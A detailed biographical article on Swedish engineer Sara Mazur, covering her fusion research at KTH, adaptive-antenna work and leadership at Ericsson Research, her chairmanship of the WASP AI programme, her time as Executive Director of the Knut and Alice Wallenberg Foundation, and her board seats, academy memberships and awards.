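# Sara Mazur: a career from Ericsson Research to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation

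## How did a fusion physicist from KTH come to lead Ericsson Research?

Sara Mazur (born 1966) is a Swedish engineer and plasma physicist. From November 2012 until 2018 she headed Ericsson Research, the research organisation of the telecoms equipment maker Ericsson. She then moved to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, established in 1917 and Sweden's largest private funder of research. There she chaired the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program (WASP), a large Swedish research programme, and on 1 January 2024 she became the foundation's Executive Director, the head of its operations. In June 2026 the foundation announced that she would step down at the turn of the year.

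Ericsson and the foundation belong to the same ownership network, and Mazur has spent most of her career within it. Members of the Wallenberg family, Swedish bankers and industrialists, have established 16 non-profit foundations. The three largest, including the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, together own 23.3% of the capital and 50% of the votes in Investor AB, according to the family's website. Investor AB, a listed holding company that the family founded in 1916, is Ericsson's largest shareholder. At the end of 2025 it had only 9.92% of Ericsson's shares but 24.82% of the votes, according to Ericsson's *Shareholders*, because it owns nearly half of the class A shares, which carry ten times the votes of class B shares. Investor AB also has 30.2% of the capital and 39.9% of the votes in the defence company Saab, on whose board Mazur has sat. The foundations directly hold a further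 8.7% of Saab's capital and 7.6% of its votes, according to Inderes' *Saab*. The companies pay dividends to Investor AB, which in turn pays its own shareholders. Investor AB's *Annual report 2025* records that SEK 3.7 billion of its SEK 15.9 billion in dividends went to the Wallenberg foundations, which give grants to researchers. Some of Ericsson's profit therefore funds research at Swedish universities, partly through the foundation that Mazur now runs.

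### Fusion research at KTH

Mazur earned a master's degree in electrical engineering in 1989 and a doctorate in 1994, both at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. She is also a docent in fusion plasma physics. Docent is a Swedish academic title for researchers with qualifications beyond the doctorate. English sources translate it as associate professor, which can mislead because a docent need not hold a university post.

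Sources disagree about the subject of Mazur's doctorate. Ericsson (2012), in the press release on her appointment as head of research, and Investor AB (2018) called it a PhD in electrical engineering. WASP's *Sara Mazur* (2021) gives the subject as plasma physics, and SKF's magazine profile *An inquisitive mind* gives plasma physics for both her doctorate and her master's degree. Mazur's own account is the most exact. In Fierce Network's *Women to Watch* (2016), she says she earned a Master of Science in electrical engineering and then a PhD in fusion plasma physics. Her research was on plasma, but the degree is an engineering doctorate and KTH has long grouped fusion research with electrical engineering, which probably explains why both labels are used.

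She worked on Extrap T1, an experiment at KTH of a type called a reversed-field pinch. Fusion researchers heat hydrogen until it becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and use magnetic fields to keep it off the chamber walls. In a reversed-field pinch, the chamber is a ring. Coils produce a magnetic field that runs the long way round the ring, and a strong current through the plasma produces a second field that runs the short way round. The plasma can then rearrange itself into a state of lower magnetic energy, in which the long-way field near the wall points backwards. This state is more stable but difficult to reach.

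Mazur and three colleagues examined this start-up phase in *MHD activity during RFP startup in Extrap T1* (Drake, Brzozowski and colleagues, 1993). Normally the voltage needed to drive the current falls once the reversed field is in place. In Extrap T1 it sometimes rose instead, which limited the current. This happened when the short-way field at the wall was less than about 1.5 times the average long-way field at the moment of reversal. The team attributed the problem to magnetic disturbances that form where the long-way field passes through zero, which at that moment is at the plasma's edge.

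Two years later, Mazur and Nordlund (1995) studied the sequence in more detail in *Overrelaxation phenomena during the formation of reversed-field pinch plasmas*, using new measurements of how the current was distributed across the plasma. When the operators set the fields up too slowly, energy collected in kinks, corkscrew-like distortions inside the plasma, before the edge field had reversed. At reversal, a second kind of disturbance, the same all the way round the short circumference, abruptly spread that energy over many smaller distortions. The current in the core collapsed, leaving a hollow profile. The paper's title calls this "overrelaxation" because the plasma had overshot the state it was supposed to settle into. A bad start also changed how the plasma struck the wall and worsened the rest of the discharge.

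Other specialists used this work. When Drake and Sätherblom (1998) simulated a ring as slender as Extrap T1's in *Numerical studies of the reversed-field pinch at high aspect ratio*, they cited a 1994 paper with Mazur as first author for the experiment. She had expected to stay in the field. "I was going to be a physics professor," she told Thomas (2016), in *Ericsson Seeks Female PhDs to Define the Future*, and she used the story to argue that young people can't plan a whole career. She explained that after ten years in academia, which must include her time as a student, she decided it was time to move into industry.

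### Adaptive antennas

Ericsson hired her in 1995 into its radio research unit, where she worked on adaptive antennas. Like plasma physics, the work depended on electromagnetic theory and on picking patterns out of noisy signals, but the practical problem was new. Mobile operators have a limited set of radio frequencies and must reuse them in nearby cells, so calls interfere with each other. An operator could add more base stations, which is slow and expensive, or divide each cell into narrower sectors, which forces phones to switch between sectors more often. Adaptive antennas offered a way to carry more calls from the same sites.

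A conventional base-station antenna sends the signal for one phone across its whole sector, so most of the energy misses the phone and some of it disturbs others. An adaptive antenna instead uses an array, in the simplest case a row of small, equally spaced elements. A signal from a phone off to one side reaches each element slightly later than the one before, and the delay appears as a shift in phase, the position of the wave within its cycle. The shift between neighbouring elements is 2πd sin θ/λ, where d is the distance between them, λ is the wavelength and θ is the phone's angle from straight ahead. The base station multiplies each element's signal by a weight, a complex number that changes its strength and phase, and adds the results. If the weights undo the shift, signals from the angle θ add up in step, while signals from other directions partly cancel.

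If four antenna elements are half a wavelength apart and a phone is 30 degrees to one side, the phase of the phone's signal shifts by 90 degrees from each element to the next. Once the weights remove that shift, the four copies of the signal add up to four times the amplitude, which is sixteen times the power. The random noise of the four receivers adds up to only four times the power, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves fourfold. The signal from a second phone straight ahead reaches all four elements at once, so the same weights turn its copies by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and they cancel out.

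In cities, though, buildings scatter a phone's signal, so it arrives from a spread of directions. *The Range Increase of Adaptive versus Phased Arrays in Mobile Radio Systems* (1999) uses computer simulations to compare two ways of handling this. A phased array aims a beam, while full adaptive combining uses whatever weights give the best ratio of signal to interference and noise, even if the resulting pattern doesn't resemble a beam. Adaptive combining is more complex to build, but scattering doesn't limit its gain in the same way.

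The method also works for transmission. The base station sends a differently weighted version of the signal from each antenna element, so that the versions reinforce each other in the direction of the phone. In GSM, the digital standard that began in Europe, transmission is harder than reception because phones receive on a different frequency from the one they send on. The base station therefore cannot measure how its own signal arrives and has to estimate a direction from what the phone sends.

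Ericsson tried both directions in a working network. Gregson (1998), in *ERICSSON TRIALS ANTENNA TECHNOLOGY WITH MANNESMANN*, reported the start of a live trial on the GSM network of the German operator Mannesmann Mobilfunk. *Adaptive antennas for GSM and TDMA systems* (Anderson, Hagerman and colleagues, 1999) summarized what Ericsson had learned from field trials since 1996 with Mannesmann and with AT&T Wireless Services, which used the American standard IS-136. Mazur is seventh of the paper's eight authors, but the last six are listed alphabetically, so her position doesn't indicate how much she contributed. Ericsson brought adaptive antennas to market in a GSM base station, the RBS 2205.

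Most of Mazur's inventions come from this line of work. She is usually credited with 69 patents, mainly on smart antenna systems for mobile networks, but sources differ on what the figure counts. In 2012 she spoke of 69 patented inventions, while Ericsson's *Sara Mazur*, a profile from after her departure, lists 69 granted patents, and one invention can yield patents in several countries. Either way, 69 is a large number for one engineer. Magnus Frodigh, who joined Ericsson a year before Mazur and succeeded her as head of research, has 29 patents according to his *Towards 6G*. Her count did not change between 2012 and 2018, which fits the account in SKF's profile that she did her inventing earlier, when she had more time for hands-on work. She also co-wrote the *Handbook of Antennas in Wireless Communications* (CRC Press, 2001).

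### From researcher to head of research

Mazur took her first management post in 1998, three years after she joined Ericsson. She was an expert in radio network research and headed the unit responsible for it. She later moved to Business Unit Networks, which develops and sells network equipment, as Vice President and Head of Systems Management. There she coordinated technology and research across the unit and made strategic decisions about which technologies to pursue. In 2016, she estimated that she had spent about half of her 21 years at Ericsson in research and half in business units, always working in research and development.

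That mixture largely explains her next appointment. On 25 October 2012 Ericsson announced that Mazur would become Vice President and Head of Ericsson Research on 19 November. She succeeded Jan Färjh, who became the company's head of standardisation and industry. Ulf Ewaldsson, the chief technology officer and her new superior, pointed to how closely she had worked with the development of the telecoms industry. In the same release, Mazur described herself as "a researcher at heart". Her record supports the release's praise, since she had done research, run a research unit and then worked with the people who had to turn research into products.

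Mazur also pushed for her own advancement to some extent. She has often said that she never planned her career, and she advises others to find something interesting and do it well. But she also told Thomas that people who want promotion should tell their managers, because "managers are not mind readers". She told Fierce Network that people should apply for interesting posts even if they might fail, since an unsuccessful application still makes their ambition known.

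Ericsson Research had about 650 researchers during Mazur's time, in a company of more than 100,000 employees. Roughly half had doctorates and the rest had master's degrees. They worked on technology five to seven years from use. Each year about 50 of them left for jobs elsewhere in Ericsson, and people with new doctorates replaced them. Mazur counted these transfers among the things her organisation delivered to the company, and her own path through the business units had been an early example.

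The main technical focus was 5G mobile networks, which were then in development. Her researchers also worked on cloud computing, digital technology for other industries and automated network management, including the analysis of large amounts of data. Outside these programmes, Mazur took part in the preparations for WASP, which started in 2015.

The Ericsson Garage, an incubator inside the company, was for ideas that fitted no programme. Anyone could propose an idea, and if the Garage accepted it, the employee left their ordinary work for a while to build a prototype. SKF gives two results: a tool for remote banking, developed with a Swedish bank, and an application made with Universal Music that streamed live events to mobile phones and could project them onto a screen. Neither is close to Ericsson's core business of network equipment, and the Garage was presumably meant for such ideas.

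Mazur conceded in the same profile that innovation can be hard in a large company with a big legacy. Her answer was that failure had to be acceptable. If a project did not lead to a product, that was all right, because "we have still learned something in the process". This is a common thing for a research manager to say, and no figures accompany it on how many projects failed or what became of them. It does suit an organisation with a horizon of five to seven years, where nobody can know at the start which technologies the market will want. (SKF is itself one of the companies in which the Wallenberg foundations have holdings, so its magazine was not a likely place for hard questions.)

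Mazur told Thomas in March 2016 that Ericsson Research had too few women, though the situation was improving. She wanted more women in leading positions, both as managers and as technical leaders, who lead an area of technology without managing staff. She thought the main obstacle was outside the company, because Ericsson Research recruited from universities, mainly people with doctorates, and too few women chose a doctorate in a technical subject. Ericsson therefore sent people into Swedish schools to introduce girls to engineering, and Mazur spent much time talking to young women herself.

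The diagnosis is plausible for new recruits, but it explains less about who advances once inside. For that, she advised women to choose their company carefully, choose their manager if possible, and ask for more responsibility. She rejected the idea that men are better suited to the work. The interview doesn't give the share of women among the 650 researchers, in 2016 or earlier, so we can't tell from it how much the effort achieved. The Swedish trade press gave her several awards in these years, some for being a role model.

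### When she left Ericsson

Sources differ on when she stopped being head of research. Ericsson gives mid-2018. Investor AB wrote on 24 April 2018, when its nomination committee proposed her for the board, that she had recently left the position. WISE (2024), a materials science programme that the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation also funds, gives 2019.

The last of these is wrong. Investor AB's statement was written at the time, and the nomination committee had a reason to get it right because it had to judge whether Mazur was independent of the company. It decided that she was not independent of Investor AB and its management because she had recently worked at Ericsson. ICSE 2018's *Magnus Frodigh*, a speaker's profile for a software engineering conference that opened in Gothenburg on 27 May 2018, already lists Frodigh as acting head of Ericsson Research. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg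 Foundation (2023) also gives 2018 as the end of Mazur's time at Ericsson.

Ericsson's "mid-2018" is harder to reconcile with April. It may loosely describe a spring departure or refer to the formal end of her employment, although Investor AB wrote as if her employment had already ended. The safest reading is that Mazur left the post by 24 April 2018, after almost five and a half years, and that Frodigh was acting head of Ericsson Research before taking over permanently. Mazur joined the foundation the same year, with responsibility for its strategic initiatives.

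## What did she do at the Wallenberg Foundation and in its AI programme WASP?

Mazur helped prepare WASP while at Ericsson and sat on its board from the start in 2015. WASP (2019) describes her as one of the first people involved and as vice chair from the beginning. She succeeded Mille Millnert as chair on 1 January 2020. Pontus de Laval, a former chief technology officer of Saab, succeeded her on 1 July 2023. According to WASP (2023), she left because she was to become the foundation's Executive Director.

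### How WASP works

The foundation announced the programme in May 2015. At first it covered only autonomous systems, such as vehicles and robots that operate without constant human control. According to WASP's (2025) report on its first ten years, investment in these systems and in AI was growing worldwide, and the founders feared that Sweden would fall behind. The programme's name soon grew to include software, and then AI in 2018.

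WASP works mainly by recruiting and training researchers. It recruits faculty through open calls and looks for people who are new to Sweden, so that Swedish universities don't just hire from each other. A standard package lets a new professor start a small research group at once by paying the professor's salary for four years and funding one or two doctoral students for four years and two postdoctoral researchers for two years each.

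The national graduate school offers courses at the partner universities, a summer school and study visits abroad. Some of its students are industrial doctoral students, who work for a company and divide their time between it and a university. Ericsson and Saab, both part of the ownership network around the foundation, are among the seven companies with the most such students.

WASP also runs research arenas, where companies and academics work together on applications, using advanced technical platforms that the companies provide and academics can't normally use. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *WASP* lists five arenas, for operational data, robotics, media and language, public safety, and medicine.

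During Mazur's chairmanship, WASP had five partner universities: Chalmers, KTH, Lund, Umeå and Linköping, which hosts the programme. Uppsala University became the sixth in February 2026, after taking part for years through affiliated research groups (Uppsala University, 2026).

### What the chair decides

The foundation's board decides how much money WASP gets. The vice-chancellor of Linköping University chose Mazur as chair, in consultation with the foundation. According to WASP's *Organization and governance*, WASP's own board governs the programme, and the programme director reports to the board. The document lists no separate powers for the chair. Under the director, management groups run the graduate school, recruitment and the other activities. The universities host the researchers, educate the students and have some influence over which fields WASP recruits in.

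Mazur therefore led a board that set the direction, but she didn't pick projects or run the programme day to day. She also had to work with strong institutions. For 2026, WASP's *Board of Directors* lists seven academics, including the chair, and four people from companies, including Magnus Frodigh, her successor at Ericsson Research.

Her influence probably owed as much to her job at the foundation, where she worked throughout her chairmanship, mostly as director of strategic research, responsible for its large programmes. This made coordination easy, but it also meant that when the foundation considered giving WASP more money, its own official for such programmes chaired WASP's board. The foundation evidently sees no problem with this, because Anders Ynnerman, a professor of scientific visualization at Linköping, has held the same two roles since January 2025.

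### Budget and results

WASP has grown several times since 2015, and figures for its size go out of date quickly.

| Date | Total budget (SEK) | Foundation's share (SEK) | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 1.8 billion | not stated separately | 2025 |
| December 2019 | 5.5 billion | 4.2 billion | 2029 |
| May 2022 | 6.2 billion | 4.9 billion | 2031 |
| Spring 2025 | 6.5 billion | 5.1 billion | 2031 |
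| 2026 | 7.2 billion | 6.2 billion | 2034 at the earliest |

The foundation's board approved the 2019 extension just before Mazur took the chair (Hansson, 2019, *Expansion of Sweden's largest research project*). She said at the time that the extra years would make it possible to develop the research arenas further. WASP (2022) announced the next increase, SEK 725 million, in the middle of her chairmanship. It included SEK 180 million for cybersecurity research and brought in a group at Luleå University of Technology.

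At least one encyclopedia article still gives WASP's total budget as SEK 6.2 billion, the 2022 figure, along with targets of 80 recruitments and 600 doctorates. That budget is out of date and easy to misread, because SEK 6.2 billion is now the foundation's contribution alone. WASP's own current figures imply that universities and industry contribute about SEK 1 billion, down from 1.3 billion in 2022, so the foundation's share of the total has risen from 79% to 86%.

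The targets have hardly changed. WASP aims for 600 doctorates, 150 of them in industry, and at least 80 research groups. It had recruited 27 researchers by December 2019, and Mazur (2021) gave the number as 42 in a February 2021 presentation. The number reached 75 by April 2025 and 83 by May 2026.

The doctorates will take longer. WASP had admitted more than 740 doctoral students by April 2025, but only a little over 180 had graduated. About one student a week now graduates, and at that rate WASP would reach 600 doctorates in 2033, within the new timetable but after the old end date of 2031. These numbers show that the programme has added many researchers to Swedish universities, but they are weaker evidence of the quality of the research or its value to industry. Most accounts of the programme's success come from WASP, the foundation and the universities it funds.

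While Mazur was chair, WASP also began to fund larger teams. Ynnerman, then programme director, started a series of grants of up to SEK 20 million over five years for groups of established researchers from different fields. The first call, in 2021, drew 35 applications, and nine succeeded after international review.

The foundation also gave SEK 300 million for Berzelius, a supercomputer for AI at Linköping University, and reserved the machine for research that it funds. Mazur's presentation lists a further SEK 70 million for computers open to researchers in all fields in Sweden.

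### Her posts at the foundation

From 2018, Mazur led the foundation's strategic initiatives, in which it picks a field that it considers important for Sweden and supports it for a decade or more. Most of the foundation's grants to individuals and projects go instead to researchers who compete with their own ideas. The four aims of the strategic initiatives in Mazur's presentation are to build up knowledge over the long term, make universities work together, attract leading researchers from abroad and cooperate with industry. By 2021, the programmes in AI and digital technology added up to SEK 10 billion until 2029. WASP was the largest, followed by a programme in data-driven life science with SEK 3.1 billion.

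In 2021 she also became the first chair of WISE, the foundation's programme in materials science. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Materials science for a sustainable world* (2021) sets out a SEK 2.7 billion plan for 2022–2033, with 25 internationally recruited research teams, 180 doctoral students and 180 postdoctoral researchers. Thirty of the doctoral places and 30 of the postdoctoral places are for people in industry. The research includes recyclable batteries, solar-driven cleaning of water and replacements for rare or hazardous materials. WISE copied its research arenas from WASP. Its board has overall authority and its directors run the operations, much as in WASP.

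Mazur argued that industry had to change faster to meet climate targets, and that companies and researchers would both gain from working together. In 2024, she told WISE that she was proudest of how well the universities had cooperated. They had made joint proposals for shared research facilities, which avoided duplication. Sven Stafström, a former head of the Swedish Research Council, succeeded her as chair on 1 January 2024 (WISE, 2024).

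Some biographical notes also list Mazur as a board member of the Wallenberg Centre for Quantum Technology, which aims to build a 100-qubit quantum computer. The foundation's announcement of her appointment as Executive Director mentions WASP and WISE but not the quantum centre, and the dates of any board service there are unclear.

She became deputy Executive Director in July 2022. On 17 April 2023 the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation announced that she would succeed Göran Sandberg, who had led its operations for 14 years. Its chair, Peter Wallenberg Jr, cited her close work with the universities and her efforts to involve companies and public bodies.

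### Grants while she was Executive Director

The Executive Director runs the foundation's operations, but its board makes the major funding decisions and outside experts review many of the applications. The foundation's record under Mazur is therefore not hers alone.

The foundation's annual grants rose from close to SEK 2.2 billion in 2022 to almost 2.4 billion in 2024 and 2.5 billion in 2025, not adjusted for inflation. Mazur had already put them at SEK 2.5 billion a year in a 2021 presentation, so the rise looks smaller over a longer period.

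Much of the new spending was on AI as a tool for other sciences. In June 2024 the foundation gave WASP SEK 70 million to promote AI methods across Swedish academic research. According to WASP (2024), the foundation also set aside SEK 125 million for newer processors for Berzelius. It also started a forest research programme in 2024, which brought the number of strategic programmes to six.

In September 2026 the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation tried supporting researchers with expert help instead of money. According to its *Wallenbergstiftelserna beviljar AI-stöd till elva forskargrupper*, eleven research groups will each get up to 700 hours of help from AI experts, or more than four months of full-time work. The experts have research backgrounds and work for a company called AI4S, which places them in the groups. The chosen projects include ones on the calibration of quantum processors,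 the treatment of epilepsy and the media debate about Swedish forestry.

The grant addresses a real problem, because a biologist with good data may not know how to use the latest AI methods and may struggle to hire someone who does. AI4S was still small at the time, with eleven employees, but it planned to recruit more. The foundation planned the next call for mid-December.

The foundation's ordinary project grants are far larger. In October 2026 it awarded SEK 900 million to 30 projects in medicine, natural science and engineering, an average of SEK 30 million each. Women lead 43% of the projects. In the foundation's *30 outstanding research projects awarded a total of SEK 900 million*, Wallenberg Jr linked this to years of pressure on universities to nominate more women.

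In the WISE interview, Mazur had made a similar argument about the Wallenberg Academy Fellows, a programme for young researchers in which 46% of the 261 fellows were women. She thought the difficulty was getting universities to nominate enough women, and that once they did, equal numbers followed. The results fit her view, but checking it would require the share of women among the nominees, which neither she nor Wallenberg Jr gave.

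WASP and WISE continued to work together after she left their boards. In November 2026 they chose four joint projects from 43 applications and split the SEK 95.3 million cost almost equally (WASP, 2026). One project will use AI to look for substances that help light break down PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants.

### What she has said about AI

Mazur usually talks about AI as a technology that Swedish industry has to master. In October 2020 she gave an interview of almost 40 minutes to *Färdplanspodden*, a podcast from the research institute RISE. WASP (2020) describes the interview as covering the development of AI and 5G and the opportunities they offer Swedish industry. The combination suited her because she had led Ericsson's research during the development of 5G. In a presentation a few months later, with the slogan "Be innovative or be history", she grouped 5G, connected devices,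 cloud computing and AI as the forces behind a new industrial revolution.

She spoke most directly about the risks and regulation of AI in the spring of 2023, after the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. In *Open AI research the only way forward*, the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) asked Mazur, as chair of WASP, about the letter. She welcomed the debate but doubted that a pause would work or was even possible. She thought the letter showed that society needed to understand AI better and so needed more research, including on AI's ethical, legal and social effects, the subject of a sister programme, WASP-HS.

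She said elected politicians must decide on regulation but need experts to advise them, and that good rules depend on knowledge from open research. She wanted a balance between precaution and the freedom to do research, and thought it would be a shame to stop "harmless research" that might save lives.

The interviewer also asked about GPT-SW3, a language model for the Nordic languages that WASP was developing with RISE and AI Sweden. Mazur wasn't worried that a pause would affect it, because the work was academic and open, not commercial. She was right that it would be unaffected, but the reason was that the letter called for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, regardless of who built them or why. This limit also weakens her broader argument, since most university research could have continued during the pause and might have used the time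 to catch up. As chair of a large AI programme, she also had a stake in the question. She did not say in the interview how dangerous she thought advanced AI might become.

Her later comments are mostly about AI in science. In the WISE interview of March 2024, she agreed with Magnus Berggren, the director of WISE, that the main challenge was getting sustainable materials to market before 2050. She thought AI and data analysis could speed up the research, and praised the joint projects with WASP for that reason. By then she was also a member of the government's AI Commission. In January 2025, when Ynnerman took over the strategic programmes, she said that AI was becoming more and more important for scientific breakthroughs (Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, *Anders Ynnerman to Head the strategic programs*, 2025). In line with that view, the foundation has funded AI for science both before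 and since.

### The change of leadership

On 25 June 2026 the foundation announced that Mazur would step down at the turn of the year, after eight years there, three of them as Executive Director. Berggren, a physicist and professor of organic electronics at Linköping, will succeed her. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *New Leadership for the Wallenberg Foundations* (2026) presents him as one of four academics who will lead the Wallenberg foundations together. Ynnerman and Siv Andersson, a professor of molecular evolution at Uppsala, are his deputies. Astrid Söderbergh Widding, a former president of Stockholm University, heads two sister foundations that support the humanities and social sciences.

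The announcement gives several reasons for the change. The foundations have grown and taken on more long-term programmes. Scientific disciplines are converging, and results find practical uses sooner. The Wallenberg family is also gradually handing over to a new generation. The foundations therefore want closer coordination between the natural sciences, engineering and medicine on one side and the social sciences and humanities on the other. They argue that hardly any one person could have the breadth and depth to lead this work.

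These reasons support a broader team but don't fully explain why the Executive Director had to change as well. The foundation will still have a single Executive Director, and Mazur could in principle have led a larger group. The announcement contains no criticism of her and doesn't make clear whether she or the board first proposed that she leave. It stresses the academic standing of the new leaders, whereas Mazur spent most of her career in industry.

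The new team also offers a good deal of continuity. Berggren ran WISE and Ynnerman ran WASP while Mazur chaired them, and Andersson helped to develop the programme in data-driven life science. Part of the change has already happened, since the foundation called Ynnerman and Andersson deputy Executive Directors in its press releases of September and October 2026. Mazur remains in office as of 6 December 2026.

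Wallenberg Jr thanked her for helping to develop the strategic programmes and hoped to work with her again. Mazur said she was grateful for and proud of her eight years at the foundation, and for the chance to strengthen Swedish basic research and support the resulting innovation. She looked forward to "finding new ways to contribute to the ecosystem around the Wallenberg family", but did not name a new post.

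## Which boards, public bodies, academies and honours belong to her record?

Mazur sat on the boards of two listed companies, Saab from 2013 to 2024 and Investor AB from 2018 to 2022. In 2018 she also had seats at a university, two research institutes and two smaller companies. She belongs to two royal academies and has advised the Swedish government on AI and research policy. Her honours run from trade press awards in 2014 to IVA's Gold Medal in 2021.

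### Company and university boards

Saab's shareholders elected Mazur to the board on 17 April 2013, five months after she became head of Ericsson Research. According to Saab (2013), she was the only new member that year. Marcus Wallenberg chaired the board both when she joined and when she left. Johan Forssell, a manager at Investor AB who later became its chief executive, was also a member. Investor AB normally works in this way, buying large stakes in companies and influencing them through their boards.

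She stayed on Saab's board for eleven years. Shareholders last re-elected her in 2023 (Saab, 2023), and she declined re-election before the meeting of 11 April 2024. Saab (2024) names one new member elected at that meeting, Anders Ynnerman, her former colleague at WASP.

Mazur joined the board of Investor AB at short notice in 2018. Sara Öhrvall, a sitting director, told the nomination committee that spring that an upcoming assignment prevented her from standing again. On 24 April the committee proposed Mazur instead, citing her experience of technology, research and development, and the shareholders elected her on 8 May, according to Investor AB (2018). Mazur declined re-election in 2022, and the shareholders elected Öhrvall back to the board on 3 May, according to Investor AB (2022).

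Mazur left Investor AB two months before she became the foundation's deputy Executive Director, and Saab three months after she became its Executive Director. Neither company said why she left, but the timing suggests that the reason was her growing work at the foundation.

Her other board seats are harder to date. Investor AB's nomination committee listed all the boards she was on when it proposed her in April 2018, so she must have joined them by then. Investor AB's later annual reports list each director's current and past posts separately, which narrows down when she left.

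| Board | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Saab | April 2013 | April 2024 |
| Investor AB | May 2018 | May 2022 |
| Chalmers University of Technology | by April 2018 | probably between May 2018 and March 2019 |
| SICS North Swedish ICT | by April 2018 | between May 2018 and March 2019 |
| RISE | by April 2018 | 2019 or early 2020 |
| Combient | by April 2018 | unclear, possibly 2021 |
| Nobel Media, later Nobel Prize Outreach | by April 2018 | end of 2021 or later |

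SICS North was a research institute for information technology, and RISE is a much larger institute that covers many fields. Combient is a company through which large Nordic firms work together on digital technology. Its chair, Tom Johnstone, a former chief executive of SKF, sat with Mazur on Investor AB's board. Nobel Media handled publicity and events for the Nobel Prize, and by the end of 2021 it had become Nobel Prize Outreach.

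Sources disagree on whether Mazur had left the Chalmers board by 2021. Investor AB (2019) lists Chalmers among her past posts, as it does in its annual reports for 2019 and 2021, but WASP (2021) still calls her a Chalmers board member in an October notice. Chalmers, a private university in Gothenburg, says that it is run as a company, Chalmers tekniska högskola AB, which is a subsidiary of a foundation. Mazur probably sat on the company's board and not the foundation's, since Investor AB's 2018 list has "Chalmers AB".

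The annual reports are more likely to be right than the WASP notice. Three of them agree, and they are meant partly to inform shareholders of the directors' other posts. The notice is a short announcement that could easily have been based on an old biography. The reports do contain slips, though. Investor AB's *Annual Report 2021* lists Combient among both her current and her past posts, so the table gives no firm date for it.

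The same reports list Mazur as a former board member of the School of Electrical Engineering at KTH, which covers the subject of her degrees, and of Wireless@KTH, a research centre there. The report for 2018 lists her position on the board of the Wallenberg Centre for Quantum Technology as current, while Investor AB (2020) lists it as past.

Several of these boards shared members, which linked Mazur's seats to each other and to her job at the foundation. Lena Treschow Torell, a physicist and former president of IVA, was on Saab's board when Mazur joined it and on Investor AB's until 2021, and she chaired Chalmers University at the end of 2018. Marcus Wallenberg chaired Saab while he was vice chair of both Investor AB and the foundation.

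An ordinary member of Saab's board received SEK 460,000 a year in 2013. At Investor AB the fee was SEK 695,000 in 2018 and SEK 780,000 in 2021. Investor AB's directors could take half of it in synthetic shares. After five years, the company pays the director the market price of one class B share in cash for each synthetic share. Until then, it credits dividends as extra synthetic shares. Mazur evidently chose this option. She had 927 synthetic shares at the end of 2018, and half of her first year's fee, SEK 347,500, would have bought that number at about SEK 375 each, close to the SEK 370 that Investor AB used as an example price that spring. The company expected its directors to build up a holding worth at least a year's fee within five years.

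### Was she an independent director?

Listed companies in Sweden tell shareholders whether each director is independent of the company and its management, and whether each is independent of the company's major shareholders. This is meant to show which directors have ties that might affect their judgement. A director with such ties can still sit on the board and vote.

In April 2018 the nomination committee considered Mazur independent of the major shareholders, but not of Investor AB and its management, because of her recent job at Ericsson.

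The first half of that assessment soon changed. By the time Investor AB signed its 2018 annual report in March 2019, Mazur was working for the foundation, a major shareholder. Investor therefore classed her as not independent in either respect, citing her recent employment at Ericsson and a consultancy agreement with the foundation. It classed her the same way in its 2019 report and repeated both reasons in its 2021 report.

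Mazur apparently worked at the foundation as a consultant, at least on paper, until the end of 2021 or later. Her biographies leave out the consultancy agreement and give her title there as if it were an ordinary job.

Mazur was the only director in these three reports who was independent of neither the company nor its major shareholders. Jacob and Marcus Wallenberg were not independent of the major shareholders, because they were on the foundation's board, and Forssell was not independent of the company, because he was its chief executive. The other seven of the eleven directors in 2021 were independent of both.

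The classification probably kept her off Investor AB's remuneration committee, which deals with executives' pay and consists of directors who are independent of the company and its management. She wasn't on the audit and risk committee either. She attended all eleven board meetings in 2019 and all eleven in 2021.

### Government assignments

By the autumn of 2024, Mazur was advising the Swedish government as a member of its AI Commission and of a new research committee (WISE, 2024). The committee advised ministers ahead of the research bill, which sets out the government's research policy. Ministers expected to complete the bill that autumn.

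Both assignments fit her earlier argument that politicians need expert advice, and they drew on her experience in industry and research funding. Her position also gave her an interest in the outcome. The foundation pays for research at the same universities that the state funds, so decisions in the bill affect what its grants can achieve. Almost anyone qualified to give this advice would have a similar interest.

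Because a commission's members produce its proposals jointly, Mazur's membership doesn't show that she favoured any particular proposal. Her own statements are a better guide to what she thinks about AI.

### Two academies

Mazur belongs to two academies whose English names are easy to confuse. IVA, the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences, brings together engineers, researchers and business leaders. She was a member of its division for education and research by April 2018. At least one encyclopedia article dates her election to 2007, five years before she became head of Ericsson Research. This is possible, since she already had a long record of patents and management, but the year is unconfirmed.

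IVA membership is common among people in her position. Of Investor AB's eleven directors at the end of 2018, nine were members of the academy or sat on its board, and most of those nine had made their careers in business.

Membership of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, is more unusual for someone from industry. The academy divides its members into classes, most of them for a scientific discipline such as physics or mathematics. Mazur is in the class for humanities and for outstanding services to science. As the second half of the name implies, its members need not be elected for their own research. WISE reported her election on 1 October 2024, along with Marika Hedin's.

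The academy placed Mazur in a class that recognised what she had done for science as a leader and funder, rather than among its physicists, despite her background in plasma physics. She had led the foundation for nine months at the time. Mazur said she was "deeply honored" and that advancing research and innovation was crucial to shaping the future.

### Awards and an honorary doctorate

Mazur's first honours came from the trade press. In 2014, when she had led Ericsson Research for about two years, the magazine *Computer Sweden* named her the most powerful woman in IT in Sweden. The telecoms newsletter *Telekomnyheterna* named her its female role model of the year. SKF mentions both awards in its profile of her but does not give the juries' reasons.

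In 2016 the business magazine *Veckans Affärer* put her first in the digital category of its annual list of powerful women in Swedish business. The category had 13 women and the whole list had 111, according to Ericsson's *Sara Mazur Named Most Powerful Woman in Digital* (2016). Alexandra Drevenlid, chief technology officer of the operator Tele2, was second, and Susana Meza Graham of the video game publisher Paradox was third.

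The jury wrote that Mazur had "650 researchers and a huge budget at her disposal" and credited her with keeping Sweden a leader in mobile technology. Such a ranking measures the power of a position at least as much as the person's achievements, and any woman who ran Ericsson Research would have been a strong candidate. The reason for the list was that few women held such posts.

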